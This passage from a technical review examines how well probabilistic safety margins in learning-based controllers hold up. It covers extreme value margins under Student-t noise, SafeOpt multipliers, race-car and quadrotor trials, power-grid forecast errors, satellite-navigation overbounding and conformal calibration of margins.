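The exact calculation for Student-t errors showed that a Gaussian margin is too narrow when the target is strict. Ye and Tang (2026), in *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances*, measured the same failure in simulated controllers and tested a margin that allows for heavy tails.

### A margin from extreme value theory

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of probability that describes the largest values of a random quantity. Ye and Tang assume that the noise is independent from step to step and that the probability of noise exceeding a given size falls as a power of that size. They call this power the tail index, $\alpha$. For Student-t noise, $\alpha$ equals the degrees of freedom.

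The controller plans a path, and feedback pulls the machine back towards it after each shock. The gap between the machine and the plan is therefore a weighted sum of past shocks. As with averaged errors, one very large shock is behind almost every very large sum, so the tail of the sum is approximately the sum of the individual tails:

$$\Pr[Z > z] \approx S\,z^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $Z$ is the gap in the safety quantity, and $S$ depends on how quickly the feedback removes a shock. Better feedback can lower $S$ but cannot change $\alpha$. Setting the probability equal to $\varepsilon$ gives the margin

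$$z = (S/\varepsilon)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 3$, making the target ten times stricter multiplies the margin by 2.15, whereas going from 1% to 0.1% multiplies a Gaussian margin by only about 1.33.

To estimate the tail from data, Ye and Tang choose a high threshold $\lambda$, keep only the errors above it, and fit a *generalised Pareto distribution* to the amounts by which they exceed it:

$$\Pr[Z > \lambda + x] \approx \frac{n_\lambda}{n}\left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma_\lambda}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

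In this formula, $n_\lambda$ of the $n$ errors exceed the threshold, $\sigma_\lambda$ is a fitted scale, and the fitted $\xi$ estimates $1/\alpha$. The formula can give quantiles beyond the largest error in the sample. The action does not affect the noise, so the margin is a fixed number for each prediction step, and the controller only has to solve a quadratic program.

### Two reactors in series

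The first test simulated two chemical reactors in series. The state contains the reactant concentration and the temperature in each reactor, relative to their normal values. Student-t noise with three degrees of freedom disturbs all four at every step. The temperature of the second reactor had to stay below 2, but Ye and Tang set the controller's target temperature to 3, so that the limit always mattered. They ran each controller for 40,000 steps and counted the steps above the limit:

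| Margin | Steps above the limit, 0.1% target | Steps above the limit, 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.72% | 1.52% |
| Extreme value | 0.11% | 0.97% |

Without a margin, the temperature was above the limit in 48% of steps. The Gaussian results are close to the exactly calculated values of 0.64% and 1.4%. At the stricter target, the extreme value margin averaged 7.06 and the Gaussian margin 3.64. Their ratio, 1.94, is close to the ratio of the exact Student-t and Gaussian multipliers, 1.91. The larger margin was safer but kept the temperature much further from its target.

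This was an easy test for the extreme value method. Ye and Tang calculated the margins from 20,000 simulated errors, about 20 of which lie beyond the 0.1% quantile. A designer could have read a similar margin directly from the sample without fitting a tail, but the study did not include a controller that used a margin obtained this way.

### Violations that come in clusters

A large shock can keep the machine over the limit for several steps. Suppose the gap follows $Z_{t+1} = \rho Z_t + w_t$, where $\rho$ is the share of a shock that remains after one step. A shock of size $w$ keeps the gap above a high level $z$ for as long as $\rho^j w > z$. The probability of being above $z$ at a given step is therefore

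$$\Pr[w > z]\,(1 + \rho^\alpha + \rho^{2\alpha} + \dots) = \frac{\Pr[w > z]}{1 - \rho^\alpha}.$$

New episodes begin with probability $\Pr[w > z]$ per step, so the number of episodes divided by the number of violated steps is

$$\theta = 1 - \rho^\alpha.$$

This ratio is the *extremal index* $\theta$, and an episode lasts $1/\theta$ steps on average. With $\alpha = 3$, the index is 0.875 for $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.27 for $\rho = 0.9$, so episodes last about 1.1 and 3.7 steps on average.

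If each step has a violation probability of $\varepsilon'$, the chance of at least one episode in $N$ steps is about $1 - e^{-\theta N\varepsilon'}$. To limit this chance to $\varepsilon$, the designer sets

$$\varepsilon' = \frac{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}{\theta N}.$$

For small $\varepsilon$, this is the union bound's share $\varepsilon/N$ divided by $\theta$, so clustering permits a somewhat narrower margin.

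In the reactor test, Ye and Tang estimated an index of 0.92. With a horizon of 12 steps, the correction lowered the per-step target from 0.1% to 0.0091%. On two million new samples, the chance of at least one violation over the horizon fell from 1.20% to 0.15%, close to the target of 0.1%. The fitted tail was needed at this stricter level because fewer than two of the 20,000 original errors would be expected to lie beyond the quantile.

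Clustering had little effect in the reactor. The union bound would have given almost the same per-step target, 0.0083%, and a margin only about 3% wider. Nearly all of the improvement came from dividing the risk among 12 steps, which makes the margin 2.2 times as wide under the power law. A Gaussian margin would grow by about a fifth.

Ye and Tang report that the extreme value margin cuts the share of individual steps with a violation roughly sixfold, and that the change cuts the chance of any violation in 12 predicted steps eightfold. Their introduction presents the second result as a further cut in the violation rate, although the two results measure different rates.

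Ye and Tang's proof of the general formula for $\theta$ assumes that all very large shocks push the state in one fixed direction. The reactor noise does not satisfy this assumption, because each of the four state variables has its own heavy-tailed noise. They therefore estimated $\theta$ from the gaps between violations in simulated runs. Clustering makes many of these gaps very short and a few very long.

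### A robot passing an obstacle

The second test simulated a wheeled robot that had to stay at least 0.8 metres from a round obstacle. Its position and heading were again subject to Student-t noise with three degrees of freedom. The robot's equations are nonlinear, so the controller approximated them with straight lines around its current plan and recalculated the margins at every step. Each controller made 300 runs with a per-step target of 0.1%:

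| Controller | Runs with a violation | Average closest distance to the boundary | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian margin | 97 (32.3%) | 0.02 m | −0.73 m |
| Extreme value margin | 9 (3.0%) | 0.22 m | −0.42 m |
| Extreme value margin, corrected for clusters | 8 (2.7%) | 0.29 m | −0.30 m |

A negative distance means the robot entered the 0.8-metre buffer, not that it hit the obstacle. Even the worst run with the Gaussian margin passed about 7 centimetres from the obstacle itself.

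The 3.0% is a share of whole runs, so it does not show that the margin missed its target of 0.1% per step. The estimated extremal index was 0.248, so violations lasted about four steps on average. At that index, a run that spent about 120 steps at the edge of its margin would have a 3% chance of a violation even if the chance at each step were exactly 0.1%.

The correction for clusters cut the per-step target to about a third, which should have reduced the number of failed runs from nine to about three, but eight still failed. Ye and Tang attribute the remaining violations to estimation error, because the controller fits the tail at every step to a new, limited batch of simulated errors.

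Both tests gave the controllers the exact equations of motion, so they check the margins against process noise but not against a wrong coefficient. Ye and Tang also softened the safety constraints with a heavily penalised slack variable. After a large shock, the controller could therefore choose a plan that broke the tightened limit, whereas the theory assumes that every plan satisfies it.

### Is a variance-based margin invalid?

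Ye and Tang reject margins based on Cantelli's inequality as "clearly invalid when the disturbance is heavy-tailed". That objection holds only if the variance is infinite, and the disturbance in their own simulations has three degrees of freedom, so its variance is finite.

The problem in these tests would be the size of the margin, which would be about 37 instead of 7 for the reactor's 0.1% target. The designer would also need the true variance. With three degrees of freedom, an estimate from data converges slowly because rare large errors dominate it.

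They also object to planning with a finite set of sampled disturbances, because the law of large numbers may fail if the noise has no mean. That problem doesn't affect the violation rate, which is an average of zeros and ones and so converges for independent samples from any distribution. But they also point out that a finite sample contains few rare events, which is a weakness of sampling.

### Shortcut multipliers in safe Bayesian optimisation

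*Bayesian optimisation* searches for the best settings of a machine, such as the gains of a controller, by trying some, fitting a Gaussian process to the results and using the fit to choose the next trial. The safe version tries only settings whose predicted performance, minus $k$ standard deviations, is above a threshold. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that published programs set $k$ to 2, 3 or 4 instead of using a proved value.

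The simulation used 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With $k = 2$, the stated band failed to contain the whole function for 27% of the data sets on average. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, as the band failed for nearly every data set with some functions and for very few with others. The failures occurred partly because the data covered inputs from 0 to 1, while the check covered −2 to 2. Far from the data, the band extends only 2 above and below zero, but a function of norm 10 can reach 10.

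They then ran SafeOpt, a widely used safe search algorithm, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. The proved multiplier is the assumed limit on the norm plus a term for noise, so it exceeds 10 when the limit is 10. Fiedler and colleagues allowed a 1% chance of an unsafe trial in a run with the proved multiplier:

| Multiplier | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Performance reached |
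|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| Proved, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| Proved, norm limit 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| Proved, norm limit 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |

The last column shows how far the best setting found had climbed from the safety threshold towards the true maximum.

The paper's text discusses the function with 28.62% unsafe runs, which the table identifies as the worst of the 100. The average of 3.95% is much lower but still above 1%. With a norm limit four times too low, the average was within the target. However, the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function within the norm limit, and the worst function had a 13% risk.

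The correct norm does not help if the kernel is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long and reported unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs. For the worst function, they reported 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000 (9.43%). The worst function's rate cannot be below the average, so at least one of these figures must be wrong, but both are far above 1%.

They propose an alternative that does not use the Gaussian process for safety. If a trial gave the result $y$, another setting at distance $d$ counts as safe when

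$$y - E - Ld \ge h,$$

where $h$ is the threshold, $E$ is the largest possible noise and $L$ is the steepest possible slope of the function. This version made no unsafe trials, nearly always started exploring and reached 90.9% of the possible performance. The absence of unsafe trials was certain in advance, because the experimenters calculated $L$ from the true function and chose noise with a known maximum. In practice, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Tokmak and colleagues object that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the norm. With Gaussian noise, no valid $E$ exists at all.

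### Estimating the missing norm

Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm using randomly generated functions. They tested this estimate on 200 functions with true norms between 1 and 10. It was too low for two functions (1%), within the 10% that the settings allowed.

The method compares the norms of 1,000 random functions and, with these settings, selects roughly the 80th largest as its estimate. If the true norm were another draw from the same distribution, it would exceed the estimate about 8% of the time. The algorithm also uses a neural network's estimate as a lower limit and never reduces its own estimate during a run. These precautions may explain some of the difference.

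They also used the method to adjust controllers in six physics simulations, ranging from a cart balancing a pole to a four-legged robot with eight actions. They trained each controller in one version of the simulator and then changed the simulator, for example by adding wind. Their algorithm improved the controllers without running any unsafe trials. SafeOpt ran many unsafe trials when its guess for the norm was low, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when the guess was high.

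### Coverage and violations can disagree

A controller can avoid violations even when its model is badly overconfident. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* measured both. In its first example, the part of the dynamics that the Gaussian process had to learn was the square of a velocity. Trained and tested on the same data, the kernels gave very different results:

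| Kernel | Typical prediction error | Average stated standard deviation | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.228 | 0.043 | 34% |
| Matérn 3/2 | 0.843 | 0.087 | 27% |
| Matérn 5/2 | 0.375 | 0.117 | 74.5% |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 100% |

The polynomial kernel did well because it can represent the true function exactly. The squared exponential kernel's typical error was more than five times its predicted standard deviation, but its predictions were more accurate than those of either Matérn kernel. A designer who compared only prediction errors would therefore have preferred it to a Matérn kernel with much better coverage.

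The controller then explored the system in 12 rounds. Coverage was 37% in the first three rounds and 100% from the fourth on. The state stayed within its limits in every round, even the first three. Counting violations cannot expose an overconfident model if the system seldom comes close enough to a limit for the error to matter.

The second example was a system of three connected water tanks. A faster, approximate Gaussian process had an average coverage of 94.5%, close to the nominal level, but coverage was 100% for the first and third tanks and only 83.5% for the second. A safety constraint on the second tank would rely on intervals that miss more than three times as often as stated.

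The controller kept all the water levels within their limits for five rounds, about 2,000 seconds in total. The test was not very demanding, because the lowest level without the safety constraint was 44.8%, just below the 45% limit. If each round counts as an independent run, five rounds without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate as high as 45% per round.

### Neural network ensembles

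Frauenknecht and colleagues tested their safety filter, UPSi, on learning controllers for a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a drone. The filter uses five neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and the size of the noise. It treats a prediction as certain if the networks mostly agree, which it measures by the ratio

$$\frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{noise variance} + \text{variance between the networks' predictions}}.$$

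The average of this ratio over the state variables had to be at least 0.7 for the cart and 0.9 for the pendulum and the drone.

They trained each controller with eight random seeds. Their curves of accumulated violations show fewer with UPSi than with XMPSC, an earlier filter for neural networks, especially for the cart and the drone. They do not tabulate the violations. Their table instead counts how often the filter failed to find an admissible plan during training:

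| Task | UPSi | XMPSC |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 11 | 142 |
| Cart with pole | 382 | 3,660 |
| Drone | 430 | 664 |

It is not a violation when the UPSi controller fails to find a plan. The controller continues with its last valid plan and applies the learner's unfiltered action only when that plan runs out.

The experiments used a simplified filter without the formal guarantee. Frauenknecht and colleagues searched over settings to choose the probability that the predicted region should contain, which gave 70% for the pendulum, 95% for the cart and 40% for the drone. The drone's 40% region still gives a wide margin because it is an ellipsoid in 12 dimensions with a radius of 3.2 standard deviations. If the errors were Gaussian, the probability of violating a single linear limit would be only 0.07%. The pendulum's 70% region has two dimensions and a radius of 1.55 standard deviations, which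 gives 6%. Because the researchers chose these values for their results, the violation curves cannot be used to test whether the stated probabilities are correct.

The filter is also too slow for a real drone, as each decision took at least 10 seconds on average. In a separate test with the cart, all 100,000 simulated paths stayed within the regions the full method predicted. For that test, the researchers used noise with a known maximum, gave the method the constants it needed and trained the networks on 30,000 simulated runs.

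### Which tests could have contradicted the assumption?

The cart test could not show whether bounded noise is a realistic assumption, because the programmers had built it into the simulated system. The same applies to SafeOpt's runs with the correct norm, since Fiedler and colleagues constructed the functions from the algorithm's own kernel. Tokmak and colleagues constructed their 200 functions from the same kernel and in nearly the same way as the random functions behind the estimate. Liu and colleagues' lunar lander had its true coefficients at the centre of the prior. Ye and Tang derived their extreme value margin from samples of the same noise that later disturbed the reactor. Such tests can uncover programming errors and excessive caution, and show how well a method works with limited data.

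How researchers generate the functions affects the result, even with the right kernel and norm. Fiedler and colleagues generated functions for the same kernel in two ways. One produced bumpier functions, and SafeOpt with the proved multiplier performed somewhat worse on them.

The tests with Student-t noise, the wrong norms and length scales, the squared velocity, the water tanks and the physics simulators could each have shown an assumption failing, but the researchers chose how far to depart from that assumption. For a 0.1% target, the Gaussian margin has a violation probability of 0.64% under Student-t noise with three degrees of freedom, but it would have been 0.31% with ten. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for their norm estimate, since in practice nobody can sample from the distribution that produced the real system.

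## Hardware trials and records of real errors

In a physical trial, the errors come from real tyres, motors and air, so researchers don't have to guess their distribution. But every run takes time and a crash can damage the machine, so they usually report few runs.

### Race cars and a test vehicle

Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger used the multi-step controller from *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* to drive a miniature car round a track as fast as possible without touching the boundaries. A standard model of tyres and steering predicted the car's motion, and a Gaussian process learned the model's errors in speed and turning rate. The controller planned 30 steps ahead, each 20 milliseconds long, and kept the predicted position at least one standard deviation from the boundary, measured in the most uncertain direction. The multiplier $k$ was therefore 1, and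 a Gaussian error exceeds one standard deviation on a given side with a probability of 16%. To make the controller less cautious, they applied this margin only to the first 20 steps.

The car first drove 20 laps with the standard model alone, driving erratically and having several small collisions with the boundaries. The Gaussian process was then fitted to 325 data points from these laps, and the car drove another 20. The average lap time fell from 10.32 to 9.61 seconds, the average one-step prediction error fell by more than half, and the car drove more consistently and safely. The paper doesn't report how many collisions each controller had.

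The earlier simulations in *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars* (2017) had a similar outcome. With process noise, the car left the track in eight cases under the controller without learning, while the learning controllers performed well.

The trial does not show how much the safety margin contributed. The learning controller had both a better model and a margin, and no run used the better model without the margin ($k = 0$). The controller without learning also missed its 20-millisecond deadline in 24% of steps, versus 0.2% for the learning controller, so late commands may have caused some of its collisions.

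The 16% also does not predict how often the car should hit the boundary, because it applies to a position planned up to 0.4 seconds ahead, and the controller measures the car's real position and replans up to 20 times before the car gets there. In *Predictive Control of Uncertain Systems*, Hewing (2020) says the method uses an approximate description of uncertainty to enhance safety. The thesis's proofs that controllers meet their chance constraints cover only linear systems.

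*L4acados* (2024), which presents software for controllers with learned models, reports trials with another miniature car and a full-size test vehicle. In an earlier simulation, the standard model assumed too much grip and the wrong driven wheels, and the car crashed. With a Gaussian process and a safety margin, the car never left the track. Before the Gaussian process had any data, its wide margin kept the car near the centre line, and the car completed 15.7 laps in the time a controller with the exact model took to complete 20.3. With 400 data points, the car completed 19.4. The real car also went from cautious driving to faster laps with sharper corners, but the paper reports no violation counts for it.

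The full-size vehicle made a double lane change at 30 km/h. The controller required a 95% probability of staying within the path limits, which corresponds to a $k$ of 1.645. The vehicle followed the path poorly with the standard model alone, but accurately after 136 data points from that drive were added. The training data and the test came from the same manoeuvre, so the result is little evidence of how the margin would perform on an unfamiliar road.

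### Margins held fixed while the controller plans

Both racing controllers save computation time by reusing the margins from an earlier plan, which made the margin too small in the braking example. Recalculating the margin for each new plan corrects this. In the braking example, a starting value of 1.5 gives successive answers of 2.08, 2.17 and 2.187, which converge to 2.19, the solution of the cone constraint.

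The controllers on the real cars performed only one such update per time step, so their margins lagged slightly behind their plans. *L4acados* also notes that a controller of this type does not account for how its actions affect the uncertainty. It slows the car when the margin leaves too little room, but never to make the car more predictable.

Some controllers solve the cone program itself. *A Computationally Efficient Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Multirotors under Aerodynamic Disturbances* (Akbari and Greeff, 2024) uses one to keep a drone's thrust and tilt within its physical limits despite uncertain drag. *Differentially Flat Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Hall, Greeff and Schoellig, 2023) uses one as a safety filter and reports that its controller needs at least ten times less computation than a standard predictive controller with a Gaussian process. Both papers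 tested their controllers only in simulation, so the hardware evidence above concerns approximations to the cone constraint.

In *Conservative to Confident*, Ostafew, Schoellig and Barfoot (2015) used a learned standard deviation to help a 50-kilogram off-road robot follow a path. The controller considered eight possible paths at the corners of a box extending three standard deviations from the prediction, and chose the steering that made the worst of them as good as possible. The largest tracking errors fell by up to 30%. A learned standard deviation can therefore be useful on rough ground, but the controller had no safety limit, so the trial cannot test a violation probability.

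### A disturbance missing from the data

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) reports flights with a quadrotor that learned to control its height between the floor and a limit of 2.8 metres. A Gaussian process estimated the vertical force missing from the model. The researchers computed a safe set that allowed for any force within a chosen number of standard deviations of the estimate. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), a later simulation study, uses three standard deviations.

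In one experiment, a fan added wind that was absent from the earlier data, so a margin calculated from those data could not be expected to cover it. The quadrotor stayed safe because the program also checked its old interval against new measurements. An interval that extends three standard deviations each way initially contains the force with a probability of 99.7%. If new data move the estimate by 2.5 of these standard deviations and halve the uncertainty, the probability that the old interval contains the force falls to 84%. When this probability falls below a set threshold, a safe controller takes over and the quadrotor retreats from the disturbed region. Without the check, the quadrotor did not stay safe in the same situation.

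The check covers only the quadrotor's current state. A stronger version would calculate the probability that the interval holds at many states together, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 at a time. According to *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, in the wind the quadrotor shrank its old safe set rather than recomputing it, a fast but overly conservative method.

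### How many clean runs are enough?

If each run breaks the limit with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that is still compatible with such a record at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$.

| Runs, all without a violation | Highest compatible violation rate | Chance of this record if the true rate is 5% |
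|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 299 | 1% | under 1 in a million |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | practically zero |

Twenty clean runs therefore cannot confirm a 1% target. A controller with a 5% violation rate would still produce 20 clean runs more than a third of the time. Even the 10% target of the drone with the hanging payload would take 29 clean flights to confirm. At 9.61 seconds per lap, the miniature car would need 48 minutes of clean laps to confirm a 1% target, eight hours for 0.1% and 11 months for one in a million.

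Comparing two controllers takes fewer runs. If one hits the boundary in 5 of 20 laps and the other in none, the difference is significant at the 5% level in a standard test.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent, but laps by one car with one fitted model are not independent. If the model overestimates the grip, it does so on every lap. Twenty laps therefore test the noise 20 times but this parameter error only once. Each further test of the parameter error would require new data and a refitted model, preferably with several cars.

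Simulations can include enough runs to measure how often a controller fails. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems* reports 1,000 runs without a safety filter in each round of learning, for a controller that used Cantelli's multiplier for a 5% risk, 4.36. In the first round, the simulated spacecraft robot collided in 51 runs when its plan saved fuel and in 227 when its plan sought informative data. After 15 rounds, the counts had fallen to 38 and 107. The paper attributes the collisions to errors in the learned model and to thrusters that reached their limits. At the first-round collision rate, a test of only 20 runs with the fuel-saving plan would have shown no collisions 35% of the time.

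### One-step errors from a robot's log

Trials produce many more prediction errors than collisions. Twenty laps of 9.61 seconds contain about 9,600 steps, and at each one the controller can compare its prediction with the measured state. Each error divided by its predicted standard deviation should follow a standard Gaussian, so about 10 of these values should be above 3.09. If the errors instead followed a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, about 62 would be above that threshold. The log of a short trial can therefore be used to distinguish the two distributions, even if the car never touches the boundary.

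The errors are unlikely to be independent, since the car takes the same corners on every lap, so an engineer should also measure the correlation between successive errors and compare whole laps. A result that shows no problem would apply only to the states the car visited and to predictions one step ahead.

For the miniature car, Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger plotted the errors in turning rate during the first lap against a band of two standard deviations and judged the match to be good. They don't report what share of the errors fell inside the band, or any test of whether the errors were Gaussian. McKinnon and Schoellig stress that the validity of safety guarantees for robots depends critically on the accuracy of the bound on model error.

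### Forecast errors in a power grid

Power grids have much longer records. The flow on a line must stay below its capacity, and the uncertainty comes from errors in forecasts of demand and generation. The flow is approximately a weighted sum of these errors, so the chance constraint has the familiar form. In the model of Roald and colleagues, the weights do not depend on the decisions, so the margins are fixed and the program is linear.

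The Austrian record contains the hourly difference between the day-ahead forecast and the actual power at 28 places over a year. Plans made without a margin violated some constraints in 80% of the recorded hours. An error centred on zero would break a limit only half the time, so the forecasts for those constraints must have been biased. The chance-constrained plans corrected the bias because they used the average recorded error as well as the covariance.

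Roald and colleagues compared five multipliers at a 10% target, and their results can also be used to check how well a Gaussian fits the errors at several distances from the mean. The third column below gives the violation rate that a Gaussian error would produce with each multiplier. The last column gives the rate in the record, averaged over the constraints at their limits unless stated otherwise.

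| Assumed distribution | Multiplier | Rate for a Gaussian error | Rate in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 1.08 | 14% | above 15% for some constraints |
| Gaussian | 1.28 | 10% | below 10% |
| Symmetric, one peak | 1.49 | 6.8% | 7% |
| One peak | 1.86 | 3.2% | 3% |
| Any shape | 3.00 | 0.13% | 0.25% |

Up to almost two standard deviations, the record agrees closely with a Gaussian. At three, the violation rate was 0.25%, nearly twice what a Gaussian predicts but below the 0.66% expected from the Student-t distribution. This fits the earlier calculation that averaging makes the centre of a distribution nearly Gaussian well before the tail. However, 0.25% of 2,207 hours is only five or six hours per constraint, so a few hours in which several lines were overloaded together could explain the difference.

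The Student-t margin did worst because it is narrower than the Gaussian one at a 10% target. Roald and colleagues recommend it mainly for targets below 3%.

The paper's Shapiro–Wilk test rejected the Gaussian, but with 2,207 values it can detect departures too small to affect a 10% margin. Among the constraints at their limits, even the one that looked least Gaussian had a Gaussian margin that almost matched the one read directly from the data. Hartigan's dip test gave values close to 1 for most constraints, which means only that the data do not contradict a single peak, although the paper takes it as confirmation of one.

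Roald and colleagues obtained errors for 54 nodes by treating two separate three-month periods as simultaneous, which probably favoured the Gaussian. A nationwide storm would appear at only about half of the nodes in this data, whereas in a real grid it could affect all of them. Errors also tend to persist from one hour to the next, so the record contains fewer than 2,207 independent tests.

An average over the whole record can also hide differences between hours. Roald and colleagues note that the distribution of day-ahead wind errors depends on the forecast and is usually skewed. For example, if the forecast is close to a wind farm's maximum output, actual output can fall far below the forecast but not rise far above it. A margin that fails 10% of the time overall could therefore fail much more often on windy days. Short-term electricity trading causes errors of almost any shape, including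 sudden jumps. Roald and colleagues suggest using the multiplier that holds for any distribution for these errors.

The record therefore matches the earlier calculations and simulations at loose targets, but it cannot be used to test strict targets. Some more recent work on power grids does not use recorded errors. Wang and colleagues, for example, drew renewable generation from a Gaussian distribution.

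### Gaussian overbounding in satellite navigation

An aircraft that lands by satellite navigation needs a bound on its position error that fails extremely rarely. For the vertical error, a common multiplier is 5.33, which a Gaussian error exceeds in either direction with a probability of one in ten million. Engineers know that the real errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian. They keep the Gaussian formula but increase the standard deviation until large errors are at least as likely under the Gaussian as in the measurements. This is called *overbounding*:

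$$\Pr[|X| > r] \le \Pr[|Y| > r] \quad\text{for every } r > 0,$$

where $X$ is the real error and $Y$ is the wider Gaussian.

The method suits navigation because a position error is a weighted sum of errors from several satellites. Suppose all the errors are independent and symmetric about zero with a single peak. The sum $Z$ of all the errors except $X$ is then also symmetric with a single peak, so the larger $X$ is, the more likely $X + Z$ is to exceed a given size. Since $Y$ is large at least as often as $X$, replacing $X$ with $Y$ cannot make large sums less likely. Replacing the errors one at a time gives a sum of Gaussians that overbounds the real sum. An engineer can therefore overbound each error separately and add the increased variances. In a controller, these variances would replace the original ones in $\Sigma$, and the constraint would keep its cone form.

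Measurements can confirm the inequality only up to about the largest recorded error. Beyond that, the engineer has to assume that the real tail stays below the Gaussian one. No Gaussian overbounds a power-law tail everywhere, because the Gaussian probability eventually falls faster than the power law.

Suppose the errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and variance 1, and the record is long enough to measure probabilities down to one in 10,000. At that probability, the real error reaches 16.2 standard deviations and a Gaussian reaches 3.89, so the engineer must widen the Gaussian by a factor of 4.16. The bound for a target failure probability of one in ten million is then $5.33 \times 4.16 = 22.2$ of the original standard deviations. The real error exceeds this bound with a probability of about 0.004%, which is lower than the 0.27% without overbounding but still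 almost 400 times the target.

The wider Gaussian can also be too cautious at looser targets. If both standard deviations in the braking example were 4.16 times as large, meeting the 1% requirement would take braking of more than 40 instead of 2.19, and no amount of braking would meet the 0.1% requirement.

Overbounding also assumes that future errors will resemble the recorded ones. A failing satellite clock can cause an error unlike any in the record, so navigation systems use separate monitors to detect such faults. Similarly, the quadrotor checked its old interval against new measurements when the fan disturbed it.

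## Margins calibrated on measured errors

Overbounding widens a Gaussian until it covers the recorded errors. A designer can instead drop the Gaussian and set the multiplier directly from the model's errors on held-out data. *Split conformal prediction* does this with a guarantee that holds for any error distribution.

### Ranking the errors

The designer splits the data in two, fits the model to the first part, and uses it to predict the safety quantity for each of the $n$ measurements in the second part, the *calibration set*. Each measurement $y_i$ gets a score

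$$r_i = \frac{y_i - m_i}{s_i},$$

where $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the predicted mean and standard deviation. The designer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes as the multiplier $k$ the score with rank

$$j = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The proof assumes only that the next score is *exchangeable* with the calibration scores, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely. The next score is then equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks, so it is at most $k$ with probability at least $j/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\varepsilon$. The model doesn't have to be right: if its standard deviations are all half the true ones, the scores double and so does $k$. Once calculated, $k$ is fixed, so the constraint remains a second-order cone constraint if $k$ is not negative.

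The rank cannot exceed $n$, so $n$ must be at least $1/\varepsilon - 1$. This means at least 99 calibration errors for a 1% target, 999 for a 0.1% target, and 999,999 for a one-in-a-million target. With fewer errors, the multiplier is infinite.

At the minimum sample size, $k$ is the largest score, which varies a lot from one calibration set to the next. With 99 independent errors, the violation probability averages 1% over calibration sets, but it exceeds 1% for 37% of them and 2% for 14%. With 999 errors and the same target, the violation probability exceeds 2% for only about 0.5% of calibration sets.

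The multiplier varies more between calibration sets when the errors have heavy tails. For the Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the exact multiplier for a 0.1% target is 5.90, but 90% of calibration sets of 999 errors give a multiplier between 4.0 and 16. If the errors in the braking example jointly followed this distribution, 19% of calibration sets would give a multiplier above 10, at which no amount of braking would satisfy the constraint.

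### An average over states and actions

The guarantee holds on average over the situations in the calibration set. Suppose a car spends 10% of its time in corners, where the model's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2, and the rest on straights, where they have a standard deviation of 1. The model's predicted standard deviation is 1 everywhere. For Gaussian errors and a large calibration set, the multiplier for a 1% failure rate is 2.83. The margin then fails 7.9% of the time in corners and 0.2% of the time on straights. With the same multiplier, a controller that spends 30% of its time in corners would have a margin that fails 2.5% of the time.

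A search for the best action causes the same problem. In the earlier example of 100 manoeuvres, the program assumed too little measurement noise. Calibrating on randomly chosen manoeuvres would raise its multiplier from 2.33 to 4.29, and random manoeuvres would then exceed their bounds 1% of the time, as intended. But the manoeuvre the search picks, which has the lowest predicted value, would still exceed its bound about 12% of the time. Calibrating on manoeuvres picked by the search would raise the multiplier to about 6.2 and reduce that rate to 1%.

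That remedy works in this example because the search picks the same manoeuvre whatever the margin. In most controllers, changing the multiplier changes the actions, so the old calibration errors no longer represent the model's errors under the new actions.

### Planning from camera images

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies split conformal prediction to robots that see only camera images. One neural network compresses the images into a *latent state* of 10 or 24 numbers, and a second predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. For a prediction error $e$ with estimated covariance $\Sigma$, the score is $e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e$. The calibrated score defines an ellipsoid of possible errors, and its square root replaces $k$. For a total failure probability of $\delta$ over a plan of $T$ steps, the method allows a failure probability of $\delta/T$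 at each step. The planner keeps all states that could result from these errors within the limits.

They tested the planner in simulation with 35 random starts and goals per task. The table gives the share of runs that satisfied the safety constraint:

| Task | Calibrated margin | Constraint without margin | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm, forbidden joint angles | 100% | 100% | 0% |
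| Arm moving a cube below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Two arms moving a rope over an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 54% |

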